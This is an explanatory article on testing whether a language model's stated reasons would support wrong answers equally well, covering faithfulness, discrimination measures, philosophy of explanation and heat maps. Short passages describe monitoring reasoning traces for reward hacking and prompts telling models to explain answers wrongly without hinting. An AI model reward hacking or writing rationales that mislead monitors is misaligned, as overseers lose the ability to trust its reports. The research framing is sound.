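# Testing whether a model's stated reasons would support the wrong answers just as well

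## What a model's stated reasons are and how people use them

A language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece by predicting what should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. They usually give reasons along with their answers, and the reasons tend to read well. Text that gives reasons for an answer is called a *rationale*. People use rationales to decide whether to believe an answer, to study how a model works, and to check a model for misbehaviour. How useful a rationale is for these purposes depends partly on whether the model could have written an equally good one for a different answer, which the reader cannot see.

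### Traces, explanations and highlights

A *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its final answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. When asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, a typical model first writes that it needs all three sides. It then uses Pythagoras' theorem to find the third side (√(25 + 144) = 13) and adds the three lengths to get 30 cm. Users do not always see the raw trace. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) distinguishes the trace from the "reasoning representation", the form in which a product organises the trace and shows it to people.

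A *post-hoc explanation* is a rationale written after the answer is already fixed. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reprints one from a dataset of sentence pairs. The first sentence describes a white race dog running on the track, the second describes a white race dog running around his yard, and the correct label is "contradiction". The explanation reads, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." A person wrote that explanation, but a chatbot also writes one when a user asks why it gave a particular answer.

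A *highlight* is a selection of words from the input, presented as the reason for the answer. Suppose a review calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and adds that the reviewer won't waste any more words on it. One could explain the label "negative" by highlighting only "extraordinarily horrendous", since that phrase is enough to show the verdict. A more thorough highlight would also include the remark about wasting words, because a reader who saw only that remark would still guess that the review was negative. A *heat map* gives every word, or every region of a picture, a score for how much it mattered. Some methods produce these scores by fitting a simpler model to the large model's behaviour.

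In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe heat maps as claims about which parts of the input mattered more than others to the decision. Researchers can test such a claim by erasing the supposedly important words and seeing whether the decision changes. Written rationales are harder to test because they can include facts that aren't in the input. For example, neither sentence about the dog mentions that race tracks are not usually in yards, so no highlight could have contained that fact. Written rationales therefore suit questions that need outside knowledge, but they can also bring in considerations that had nothing to do with the answer.

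The order of writing also matters, because the reasons can affect the answer only if the model writes them first. *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) tested models in both orders: "predict-then-explain", where the answer comes first, and "explain-then-predict", where the model writes its reasons and then takes them as input to its answer. Even reasons written first may have no effect, since the model may already be heading for a particular answer before it starts writing them.

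### Where the reasons come from

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. People constantly justify things in that text, so a pretrained model can already continue "The answer is B because" sensibly. Researchers also collected explanations, both to train models to explain their own predictions and as a standard for grading the explanations that models wrote. In 2021, Wiegreffe and Marasović counted 65 datasets with textual explanations, most of them written by human annotators. The dataset containing the race dog example covers about 569,000 sentence pairs.

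Siegel and colleagues contrast two ways of getting an explanation from a more recent model. A model with only pretraining needs to see examples first, so they gave it ten questions with human-written explanations, and it continued the pattern. An instruction-tuned model, which has been further trained to follow requests, will give an explanation when asked, without examples.

Reasoning traces have a somewhat separate history. Telling a model to think step by step before answering often improves its answers, because the steps break a problem into manageable parts. Companies then began to train models to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) dates the company's turning point to mid-2023, when early results gave it confidence that it could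 scale up this training and so let pretrained models form their own chains of thought. The resulting "reasoning models" write a trace before they answer.

None of these methods by itself rewards a model for reporting accurately how it reached an answer. Imitation teaches a model what a person would say in support of a label. Instruction tuning favours text that users find coherent and helpful, which *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives as one reason why models' explanations are so convincing. The paper also suggests that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no separate access to what went on inside it. This last point is disputed, and Siegel and colleagues cite work claiming that language models have some capacity for introspection. Reasoning traces are more likely than post-hoc explanations to reflect how the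 model reached its answer, at least on hard problems, because the model may need the written steps to get there.

### What people use them for

People most often use a model's stated reasons to decide whether to trust its answer. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction usually can't check the reply, so they judge it by the stated reasons. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* notes that developers increasingly repurpose reasoning outputs as explanations for users. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reproduces this situation in an experiment in which participants can't verify a solution and must accept or reject it with the help of a reasoning trace, a summary of the trace or a post-hoc explanation.

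Researchers also read rationales to understand the model. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers on chain of thought, dating from April 2024 to June 2025, and had GPT-4o sort them by how much they relied on traces as an account of what the model was doing. In 21.7% of them, the method or the safety argument depended on the trace being such an account. Another 15.2% presented traces to readers as explanations but did not otherwise rely on them. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and in autonomous systems such as self-driving cars (14 of 37). The practice is clearly widespread, though I would not rely on the exact percentages, because GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts and the groups for single fields are small.

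The third use is watching for misbehaviour. A *monitor* is a person or another model that reads a model's output or its trace for signs of unwanted conduct. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reading the trace can work far better than watching actions and outputs alone. OpenAI already monitors traces to catch, among other things, reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. It also uses other safeguards, and its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that runs from probes of the model's internal activity to human responders. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes, from admittedly imperfect proxies, that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

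These uses require different things from a rationale. A user deciding whether to believe an answer needs reasons that look better when the answer is right. An engineer looking for the cause of an error needs reasons that match what the model did. A monitor needs less, since a trace that omits a lot is still useful if it contains some sign of bad intent, as Barez and colleagues point out.

### Right, plausible, faithful

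It is easy to confuse whether an answer is right, whether its rationale is *plausible* (convincing to the people who read it), and whether the rationale is *faithful* (reflecting what actually produced the answer). Jacovi and Goldberg complained in 2020 that many researchers did not distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, and they gave an example of the harm this could do. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with an obviously bad one.

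Plausibility, unlike faithfulness, depends on the reader. Medical vocabulary may impress a patient even when a doctor would spot a mistake in it, so Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to take their raters' expertise into account. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

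Finding out whether a rationale is faithful therefore requires an experiment on the model. Siegel and colleagues insert a random adjective or adverb into a question. If the extra word changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. An explanation could get full marks on an earlier version of the test by repeating the whole question, because that version measured only how often explanations mentioned the words that had changed an answer. Siegel and colleagues instead compute the correlation between whether the word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it, so always repeating the question no longer helps. Across 62 models, the larger ones scored better. However, the test covers only the inserted words, so a good score doesn't show whether the rest of an explanation is faithful.

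Barez and colleagues set a more demanding standard. The steps in a trace must make a difference to the conclusion, the conclusion must really depend on them, and the trace must disclose every critical cause. They illustrate the second condition by adding to the triangle problem a false hint that 5, 12 and 13 add up to 32. A model might copy the hint and answer 32 cm without mentioning it. They also want the reasoning to be sound but treat this less strictly, since a model can faithfully report bad reasoning.

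Right and wrong answers alike can come with faithful or unfaithful rationales. An unfaithful explanation can even help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heat maps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the heat maps than without them, because the sensible-looking ones accompany the right answers, but the heat maps would reveal nothing about how the model decided. A gain in users' accuracy is therefore no evidence that the explanations are faithful.

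Developers have a commercial reason to favour plausible explanations, since users like ones that are easy to read. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that meeting this demand may make explanations less faithful, but it does not measure this effect.

### Two spoons in a room

A metal spoon and a wooden spoon have lain in the same room overnight. Which is colder: metal, wood, or neither?

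Someone arguing for "metal" might write:

> The metal spoon is colder. The difference is obvious when you touch them both. Metal loses heat quickly, so it cools overnight, while wood is an insulator and keeps its warmth.

And someone arguing for "neither":

> Neither is colder. Both spoons have been in the same room all night, so both have reached room temperature. The metal one only feels colder because it draws heat out of the hand faster.

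The right answer is "neither". *Getting Warmer/Getting Colder* (2019), an American Physical Society guide for teachers, explains why. Away from any direct source of heat, metal and wood in the same room will both show about 24°C on a thermometer. Skin is at roughly 34°C, so heat flows from the fingers into whatever they touch, and it flows faster into metal. That flow makes people feel coldness, which differs from the object's temperature, as the review *Material recognition based on thermal cues* also explains.

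Much of the rationale for "metal" is nonetheless true. Metal feels colder and gives up heat quickly, and wood is an insulator. The mistake is assuming that the wooden spoon would still be warm by morning. Many people find this reasoning natural. *Warm feeling*, a classroom worksheet from the University of York Science Education Group and the Salters' Institute, cites a study of 344 pupils aged 14 to 16, over 35% of whom thought that a plastic chair contains more energy than a metal one because it feels warmer.

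A thermometer would show whether the answer is right. The plausibility of each rationale depends on the reader, and both may well seem plausible to someone who has forgotten their school physics. Neither text shows whether it is faithful. A model might answer "neither" because the puzzle was in its training data and add the physics afterwards, or it might answer "metal" because of the same association with cold that its rationale describes.

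In practice, the reader sees only the rationale for the answer the model gave. Suppose a reader who does not know the physics finds the case for "neither" convincing and accepts the answer. If the model had answered "metal", the same reader would have seen the rationale for that answer instead, and might have found it convincing too. If so, the rationale may not have helped the reader judge whether the answer was right.

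## The test: could a wrong answer have been justified as well?

A researcher can ask a model for the case it would have made for "metal." A rationale is evidence for its answer only to the extent that the model could not have written an equally good one for a wrong answer. Researchers can test this experimentally by measuring *discriminativeness*, which is how far a rationale, or a source of rationales, separates the right answer from its *rivals*. A rival is any answer other than the one the rationale explains. Philosophers who write about questions of the form "why this rather than that?" call it the foil.

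### Changing the answer or changing the text

In the *answer-swap test*, the researcher keeps one rationale and changes the answer paired with it. A *judge* (a person or another model) rates how well the same text supports each possible answer. In the *rival-rationale test*, the researcher keeps the question and has the explainer write a rationale for each possible answer. The judge rates how well each rationale supports the answer it was written for.

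Some notation makes the difference exact. It is this reference's own, not a standard. Let S(x, a, r) be the support a judge sees in rationale r for answer a to question x, on whatever scale the judge uses, and let r_a be the rationale the explainer wrote for answer a. The answer-swap margin is

> S(x, a, r_a) − the highest S(x, b, r_a) over all rivals b

This formula uses only one text. A margin of zero means the judge finds that the text supports some rival as well as it supports the original answer. A negative margin means the text fits a rival better than the original answer.

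The rival-rationale score compares different texts. If t is the right answer and b a wrong one, the score is

> the probability that S(x, t, r_t) > S(x, b, r_b)

taken over many questions and wrong answers, with a tie counting as half. At 0.5 the judge might as well toss a coin. At 1 the right answer always gets the better rationale.

Computing a margin doesn't require knowing the right answer, and a rationale for "metal" can have as large a margin as one for "neither". A large margin therefore shows only that a text points clearly to one answer. The rival-rationale score does require an answer key, because it measures whether the right answer has the better rationale.

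Two papers from 2024 use similar procedures to estimate how confident a model should be. In *Cycles of Thought*, a model explains why a candidate answer could be correct. The explanation is then put into a prompt that ends with "The correct answer is", which the model completes. The explanation stays fixed while the answer can change, much as in the answer-swap test. *Think Twice Before Trusting* is closer to the rival-rationale test. The model writes a justification for each candidate answer before it assesses the one in question, which is meant to reduce its overconfidence in its own answers. Because the same model writes and weighs the justifications, it may well miss its own mistakes.

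### Four rationales about the spoons

Here are four rationales for the spoon question:

- A generic remark, offered for "neither": "Materials differ in how they exchange heat with their surroundings."
- A restated answer: "Neither spoon is colder, because they are at the same temperature."
- An invented fact, offered for "metal": "Metal keeps giving off heat until it is several degrees cooler than the air."
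- A sound argument: the earlier case for "neither", that both spoons have reached room temperature and the metal one only feels colder.

The judge in this example is hypothetical and can follow an argument but can't look up facts about materials. The scores below, out of ten, are made up to show how the tests can disagree.

| Rationale | Support for its own answer | Highest support for a rival | Answer-swap margin | Support for a rival from the same kind of rationale |
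| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generic remark | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Restated answer | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Invented fact | 8 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Sound argument | 9 | 1 | 8 | 4 |

The generic remark fails both tests. It fits "metal" just as well as it fits "neither", and an explainer could attach it to any answer.

A rationale that only restates its answer has a good margin, since a text that says the spoons are equally cold can hardly support "metal". But the rival-rationale test exposes it, because "The metal spoon is colder, because its temperature is lower" is just as easy to write. Researchers call this *label leakage*, where the rationale reveals its answer by restating it but does nothing to support it.

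The invented fact does slightly better on the margin but no better against a rival explanation. An explainer arguing for "wood" could reply that wood loses moisture overnight and that evaporation keeps it cool. Both claims about materials are false, but this judge has no way to check either one.

The sound argument passes both tests because it accounts for the best evidence on the other side, which is how the metal spoon feels. Anyone arguing honestly for "metal" has to suppose that the wooden spoon stays warm all night in the same room, and an attentive judge will mark that down. But an explainer willing to invent things could submit the argument that scored 8 instead of the one that scored 4, and the sound argument would then win by only a point. The outcome therefore depends on how much the explainer is willing to invent as well as on the judge.

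Leaks and inventions are common in real data. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) examined rationales for commonsense questions, written by crowdworkers and by models, and found that every type leaked the correct answer. The models' rationales were also often false. One example is the claim that carpets are made of wood. Another rationale begins "All the other options are incorrect", which an explainer could write for any option.

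A judge who rates only support will also overlook false statements that favor the verdict. *Judging the Justification* (2026) describes a model comparing two solutions to a travel-time problem. The first correctly arrives at about 6.62 hours, while the second makes a unit conversion error and arrives at about five minutes. The model wrote two rationales for preferring the first solution. One identified the conversion error. The other called the five-minute figure factually correct and attributed the preference largely to presentation. Both rationales got nearly identical scores for supporting the verdict, and only separate scores for soundness and coverage distinguished them.

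### What a convincing rationale should do to one's confidence

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. Before reading any rationale, a user should be 60% confident in a given answer. Suppose the user then finds the rationale convincing for 90% of the right answers (540) and 80% of the wrong ones (320). Of the 860 answers with convincing rationales, 540 are right, or about 63%, so a convincing rationale should raise the user's confidence by about three percentage points.

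With a different explainer, the user might find the rationale convincing for 90% of the right answers but only 20% of the wrong ones. Then 540 of the 620 answers with convincing rationales would be right, or about 87%.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

> odds after reading = odds before reading × (share of right answers with a convincing rationale ÷ share of wrong answers with a convincing rationale)

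The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*, which is 1.125 for the first explainer and 4.5 for the second. Both explainers are convincing on 90% of their right answers, so someone who studied only right answers could not tell them apart. They differ only in how often their rationales for wrong answers are convincing.

When a rationale doesn't convince the user, their confidence should fall to about 43% with the first explainer and about 16% with the second.

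If the ratio is exactly 1, reading the rationale should not change the user's confidence, which may already be high. If a model is right 95% of the time on such questions, its answer deserves 95% confidence even if its rationales are worthless as evidence. This also makes a judge's raw accuracy a poor measure of a rationale. As Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, a judge who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time will be right 90% of the time without reading any rationales.

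Their own measure, *balanced verifiability*, removes that advantage. They sort answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether a rater judged it correctly before seeing the justification. They then average the accuracy of raters who see the justification, weighting each group equally. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5. Across seven language models, the most accurate ones tended to have some of the lowest scores, mainly because raters were worse at catching those models' wrong answers. The raters in that comparison were themselves language models, so the result may not carry over to people. It is mathematically possible, though, for a better model to deserve more trust overall while its rationales do less to show which of its answers to distrust.

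### Telling right from wrong, and being ready to accept

The rates of 90% and 80% depend on both how well the user tells right answers from wrong ones and how readily they accept any answer. Psychologists separate these two factors with *signal detection theory*, which they first applied to experiments on perception. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain the method in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. A judge forms an impression of each item. The strengths of these impressions form one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong answers, usually with some overlap. The judge accepts an item if the strength of its impression exceeds a threshold.

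Let H be the share of right answers the judge accepts (the hit rate) and F the share of wrong answers the judge accepts (the false-alarm rate). The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

> d′ = z(H) − z(F)
>
> c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The first quantity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is *discriminability*, the distance between the centres of the two curves. A judge with a d′ of 0 cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The second, c, is the *decision criterion*, the position of the threshold relative to the point where the curves cross. A judge with a c of 0 leans neither way, and a judge with a lower c is readier to accept. Some papers leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning of c, so it helps to check each paper's formula before comparing studies.

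The user in the 90%-and-80% example has a d′ of 0.44 and a c of −1.06, while the user in the 90%-and-20% example has a d′ of 2.12 and a c of −0.22. The first user barely discriminates and accepts nearly everything.

A percentage of correct judgements can hide this distinction. An article on signal detection in the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, compares two people trying to recognise faces they have seen before. One correctly recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but mistakes half of the new ones for old. Their overall accuracy is 84% and 74%, but both have a d′ of about 2, so their memories are equally good. The second person is more willing to say they know a face.

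A rationale can change d′ or c. If it raises d′, the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If it only lowers c, the judge accepts more right answers and more wrong ones, and may feel better informed without being so. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) use these formulas in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, a study of AI models that judge answers about images. They report that plausible explanations lowered c on average without clearly changing d′.

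The two measures are independent only if both curves are normal and equally wide. Otherwise d′ changes when the threshold moves, even though the judge is just as good at telling the answers apart. The formulas also fail when a judge accepts all or none of the items in a group, because z is then infinite. A common fix is to replace a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of items in the group.

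In the rival-rationale test, the judge sees two rationales together and picks the better one, which requires no threshold, so c drops out. Under the same assumptions, the proportion of correct picks should be Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and converts standard deviations back into a proportion. A d′ of 0.44 corresponds to a rival-rationale score of about 0.62, and a d′ of 2.12 to about 0.93. The conversion is rough because the two rationales in a pair concern the same question, and comparing them may be easier than judging one answer at a time.

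### Theories and people that can explain anything

Philosophers worried about explanations that fit everything long before language models existed. Popper (1962), in *Science*, the opening chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations*, describes his growing unease in Vienna in 1919 with the psychology of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. He once told Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it easily, without having met the child. When Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", Popper replied that this new case presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold.

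In Popper's main example, one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another gives his life trying to save a child. On Freud's theory, the first suffers from repression and the second has achieved sublimation. On Adler's, both suffer from feelings of inferiority: the first needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and the second that he dares to attempt the rescue. Popper came to see this ability to explain either act as a weakness of the theories, though admirers considered it their great strength. He contrasted them with Einstein's theory of gravity, which predicted that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. If astronomers had found no shift, the theory would have been refuted.

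Popper wanted to distinguish science from pseudo-science, and he did not think Freud and Adler were wrong about everything. He objected that each of their theories fit opposite outcomes, which corresponds to failing the answer-swap test. Unlike those theories, a language model can change its premises for each answer. It might defend "metal" by citing the rate at which metal loses heat, and "neither" by citing a night at room temperature. Each text might then pass the answer-swap test easily, and only the rival-rationale test would show how little the model's arguments are worth.

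*Your Strength as a Rationalist* (Yudkowsky, 2007) applies the idea to the person doing the explaining: "If you are equally good at explaining any outcome, you have zero knowledge." Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, gives an example from an online chatroom, where someone asked for advice on behalf of a friend. The friend had sudden chest pains and had called an ambulance, but the paramedics had told him it was nothing and left. Yudkowsky had read that ambulance crews always had to take such callers to hospital. He still explained the story to himself by reasoning that the paramedics must have been sure, since doctors had often been calm about symptoms that alarmed him, but the friend had made it up.

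A language model that can justify wrong answers as well as right ones may still have knowledge that shows in its accuracy but not in its rationales. Similarly, a debating coach can make a good speech for either side and still know which side is right, but the audience can't tell from the speech which side the coach believes.

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2018) turns Popper's idea into an account of statistical evidence. She argues that data are no evidence for a claim if the method was practically guaranteed to find agreement whether or not the claim was true, a situation she calls "bad evidence, no test". One of her examples is a cancer-treatment model from Duke University. According to a student whistleblower, its developers kept only the samples that fitted it best. When researchers elsewhere properly separated the data for building the model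 from the data for checking it, its predictions were no better than chance.

A claim passes a *severe* test only if the data agree with it and it would probably not have passed so well if it were false. For rationales, the second condition means that the model would probably have failed to write anything as convincing for a wrong answer. An explainer that convinces on 80% of its wrong answers falls far short of that. Mayo also observes that a claim can be probable without being well tested. Physicists thought the Higgs particle very likely existed before they regarded it as well tested, around 2012. Similarly, an accurate model's answer can be probable but not well tested if its rationale is worthless.

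Mayo argues in *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) that likelihood ratios are not enough to measure evidence, for two reasons that both apply to rationales. One is selection. If a chatbot drafts twenty rationales and shows only the most convincing, the text looks the same as if it were a first draft, but it is weaker evidence because a convincing rationale for a wrong answer is easier to find among twenty drafts. The 1,000-question calculation can account for this if the researcher measures the two rates with the selection in place. The 80% would then rise. Judging only how well a single text fits its answer, and not how the text was produced, would miss the problem.

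Her other reason is that a comparison may leave out the rivals that matter. One white swan overwhelmingly favours "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it is almost no evidence that the figure is 90% rather than 30%. Likewise, we learn little when a rationale for "neither" easily beats one for "wood" if nobody argued for "metal". The answer-swap margin therefore uses the highest-scoring rival rather than the average one, and a researcher running the rival-rationale test should include the wrong answers people find most tempting.

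### What a failed test does not prove

Some questions, such as whether a town should close its high street to cars, have good reasons on both sides and no right answer, so the rival-rationale score can't be computed for them. Other questions have a right answer that the available evidence doesn't settle, as when a patient's symptoms fit two illnesses until the blood test comes back. A low score then doesn't mean the explainer did badly, although the reader still can't use the rationale to pick the right illness. A rationale that honestly sets out the evidence for both illnesses will have a small answer-swap margin, so training a model to maximise the margin might teach it to leave out the evidence for one of them.

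The judge may also be at fault, since S, like plausibility, depends on the reader. Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence of how much this matters. They had 19 undergraduates judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the question and answer, and 80.9% of the time when they could also read the justification. Three language models that had to answer immediately were right 55.0% of the time without the justifications and 84.8% with them. When the same models could reason first, they were right 85.0% of the time without the justifications.

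Most likely, the justifications supplied working that the students had already done and the models had not. The students' slight decline deserves little attention, since each of them judged only eight answers per condition and the gap is about four judgements in 152. But the same texts clearly helped the models and not the students, so a rival-rationale score applies to a particular combination of explainer, judge and type of question. To find out where a failure comes from, a researcher can give the same rationales to a more expert judge. If the expert can tell the rationales for right answers from those for wrong ones, the information was there and the first judge missed it, though the first judge still can't rely on the rationales.

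In the rival-rationale test, the model argues for a wrong answer because the researcher told it to. Complying with such an instruction shows skill and obedience rather than dishonesty. Researchers routinely give instructions like this. For example, one prompt in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tells a model to answer a question correctly but explain the answer wrongly, without hinting that the explanation is wrong.

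This does limit what a user can learn from the test, because the user needs to know how often the model is convincing when it gets something wrong unprompted. The Bayesian calculation also depends on that rate. Arguments written on request might overstate it, because a model told to defend a wrong answer may hide an error that it would leave visible if it had made the mistake honestly. They might also understate it, because the wrong answers that models reach by themselves may be the ones with the best arguments. Cai and colleagues use both kinds of wrong answer. Their main set of 180 questions includes 96 that the answering model got wrong by itself, and for another 70 easy questions they had it produce a wrong answer deliberately. What a model can argue on request matters most when the model might favour an answer for a reason other than its correctness, such as a hint from the user.

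### A faithful rationale can fail

A rationale can fail the test and still be faithful. Suppose a model answers "metal" because its training text often describes metal as cold, and explains, "People usually describe metal as cold." This explanation is faithful to what produced the answer, but it is poor evidence about the temperature of a spoon. If another model answered "neither" and reported its reason just as faithfully, a judge might find the two explanations equally persuasive.

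An unfaithful explanation can also separate right answers from wrong ones. A model might remember from its training data that a theorem is true, answer "true" on that basis, and only then work out a proof. The proof is unfaithful as an account of where the answer came from. But nobody can write a valid proof of a false statement, so a judge who can check proofs can use it to tell right from wrong perfectly. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary heat maps, which highlight sensible words only when the system is right, are a cruder example.

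People, too, can give reasons that lack both properties. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychological research in which experimenters secretly switched the outcome of a person's choice, and the person then gave convincing reasons for the switched outcome. Those reasons cannot have produced a choice the person never made. If people can defend the option they rejected as readily as the one they picked, their reasons also do little to show which one they picked. The paper concludes that a plausible rationale from a language model shows that the model can generate rationales, not that it has explained a decision.

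A researcher can measure discriminativeness with only the model's texts, a judge and an answer key, treating the model as a black box. Measuring faithfulness requires intervening on the model itself, as Siegel and colleagues did with their inserted words. A model could write equally convincing cases for "metal" and "neither" on request and still report its actual reasons whenever it answers the question for itself.

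## Explaining why this answer rather than another

Someone who asks why a model answered "neither" to the spoon question often wants to know why it didn't answer "metal". A *contrastive explanation* explains why a model gave one answer rather than a specific alternative. This seems to directly address the problem of rationales that would fit any answer, but an explanation needs more than the words "rather than" to be contrastive. Philosophers had worked out what such an explanation requires before researchers built one for a language model.

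### The foil in a why-question

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. The question has a topic, the fact to be explained, and a *contrast class*, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The same words can express different questions, depending on the contrast class. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why he ate it rather than the pear, in which case "Eve offered him an apple" is a good answer. If they want to know why he ate it rather than refusing it, a good answer would describe his motives.

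Van Fraassen also suggests, with less confidence, considerations for grading an answer, including how likely the reason is to be true and how far it favours the topic over the rest of the contrast class. In his example, an outcome starts level with nine others, each with a probability of 0.099. Learning the reason lowers the outcome's probability to 0.090 but leaves it far more probable than any alternative. (If the other 999 outcomes share the remaining probability equally, each has about 0.0009.) The reason is a good one even though it makes the outcome slightly less likely, so a judge who rated only the support for the outcome itself would underrate the reason.

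To grade an answer this way, the grader has to set aside the knowledge that the topic is true. Someone who already knows that Adam ate the apple assigns that claim a probability of 1 whatever reason they hear. The same applies to a judge who has seen the answer key before reading a rationale.

This way of grading has the same loophole as the answer-swap margin, because a reason can score well by restating the answer. Van Fraassen gives the highest score for favouring to any reason that implies the topic and rules out the alternatives, and "Adam ate the apple and nothing else" does both. A separate criterion has to exclude restatements. In his theory that criterion is relevance, which means the reason must be of the kind the questioner is asking for.

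In *Making a Difference*, Lipton calls the alternative the foil, and other writers have adopted his terms "fact and foil". Suppose Johnson took steroids and won a race. The steroids help to explain why he won, but they explain why he won rather than Christie only if Christie took none. If both runners took them, the steroids are still a cause of Johnson's win.

To explain why one thing happened (the fact) rather than another (the foil), Lipton's rule is to look for a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. He compares this to a controlled experiment, in which two cases differ in one respect. He rejects the simpler idea that it is enough to explain the fact and add that it ruled out the foil. On that view, if steroids explained why Johnson rather than Christie won, they would also explain why Johnson rather than Williams won, even if Williams had taken them too.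 Lipton admits that his rule is too simple as it stands, partly because real cases seldom differ in only one way.

"Metal feels cold to the touch" breaks this rule when someone offers it as a reason to answer "metal" rather than "neither", because the metal spoon would feel cold whichever answer was correct.

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) brought these ideas to AI researchers, who he thought were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He surveyed more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy and psychology. One of his main findings was that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't name the alternative. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the alternative is leaving the door closed. It is a bad answer if the alternative is turning on the air conditioning,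 since being hot would explain that as well.

Miller also imagines a program that identifies insects and spiders in pictures. "It has six legs" explains why the program chose "beetle" rather than "spider", without any mention of eyes or wings. But flies have six legs too. To explain "beetle" rather than "fly", the program would have to cite the number of eyes, since Miller's simplified beetle has two and his fly has five. Contrastive explanations can be short because they address only some of the rivals, so a reader with a different rival in mind may learn nothing.

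Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber deny that every why-question implies a foil, an unstated alternative to what happened. They think that people who ask out of curiosity may want a full causal explanation.

He also separates explaining a decision from justifying it. Heat maps are meant to explain decisions. A chatbot's written rationale usually reads as if it does both, which makes it harder to tell what a contrast in the text is meant to show.

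### Heat maps for a chosen class

An image classifier gives a score to every class it knows and picks the class with the highest score. A researcher can therefore ask for a heat map for any class, including one that the classifier rejected. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, does this for convolutional networks, which run many small pattern detectors over a picture. Each detector, called a channel, produces a coarse grid that records where it found its pattern. Grad-CAM works in four steps:

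1. Choose a class and take its score.
2. Compute the gradient for each channel, which is how much the score would rise if that channel were slightly more active.
3. Add up the channels' grids, using the gradients as weights.
4. Set negative values to zero and stretch the result to the size of the picture.

Changing the class changes the gradients, which ought to change the map. But *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example in which another kind of heat map barely changes. For the same picture of a dog, the map showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the one for "transverse flute".

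Rudin objects to the habit of demonstrating a method with heat maps for the correct class only. The maps could be identical for every class, even if the classifier were always wrong. Someone who sees only the husky map sees a highlighted dog and may well conclude that both the classifier and the heat map are working, though by the answer-swap test that map supports "flute" just as well.

But identical maps don't prove that a method has misrepresented the network. The dog may raise the husky score and lower the flute score, so the same region matters to both. A map that shows only which regions matter can't show whether they raise or lower a score. Rudin recommends avoiding such explanations in high-stakes decisions and using models simple enough to understand directly.

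Some methods barely use the class. They start from the chosen class and work backwards through the network, multiplying a list of numbers by a table of weights at each layer. The class affects only the starting list. If the method changes the tables so that they contain no negative numbers, repeated multiplication tends to make different starting lists more alike. For example, applying a table with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) five times turns (1, 0) into (122, 121) and (0, 1) into (121, 122), so two lists that had nothing in common become almost the same.

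Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) proved a result of this kind in *When Explanations Lie*, and found that most of the methods they examined were insensitive to the network's later layers. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) had already shown that two popular methods largely reconstruct the input image. An explanation map that does this can look sharp and sensible while containing little information about the decision.

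### Measuring the overlap

Researchers have several names for the property that Rudin's example lacks, including class sensitivity, target sensitivity and output contrastivity. The names vary partly because there are so many measures. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications on automatic ways to evaluate explanations and sorted their measures into 41 groups.

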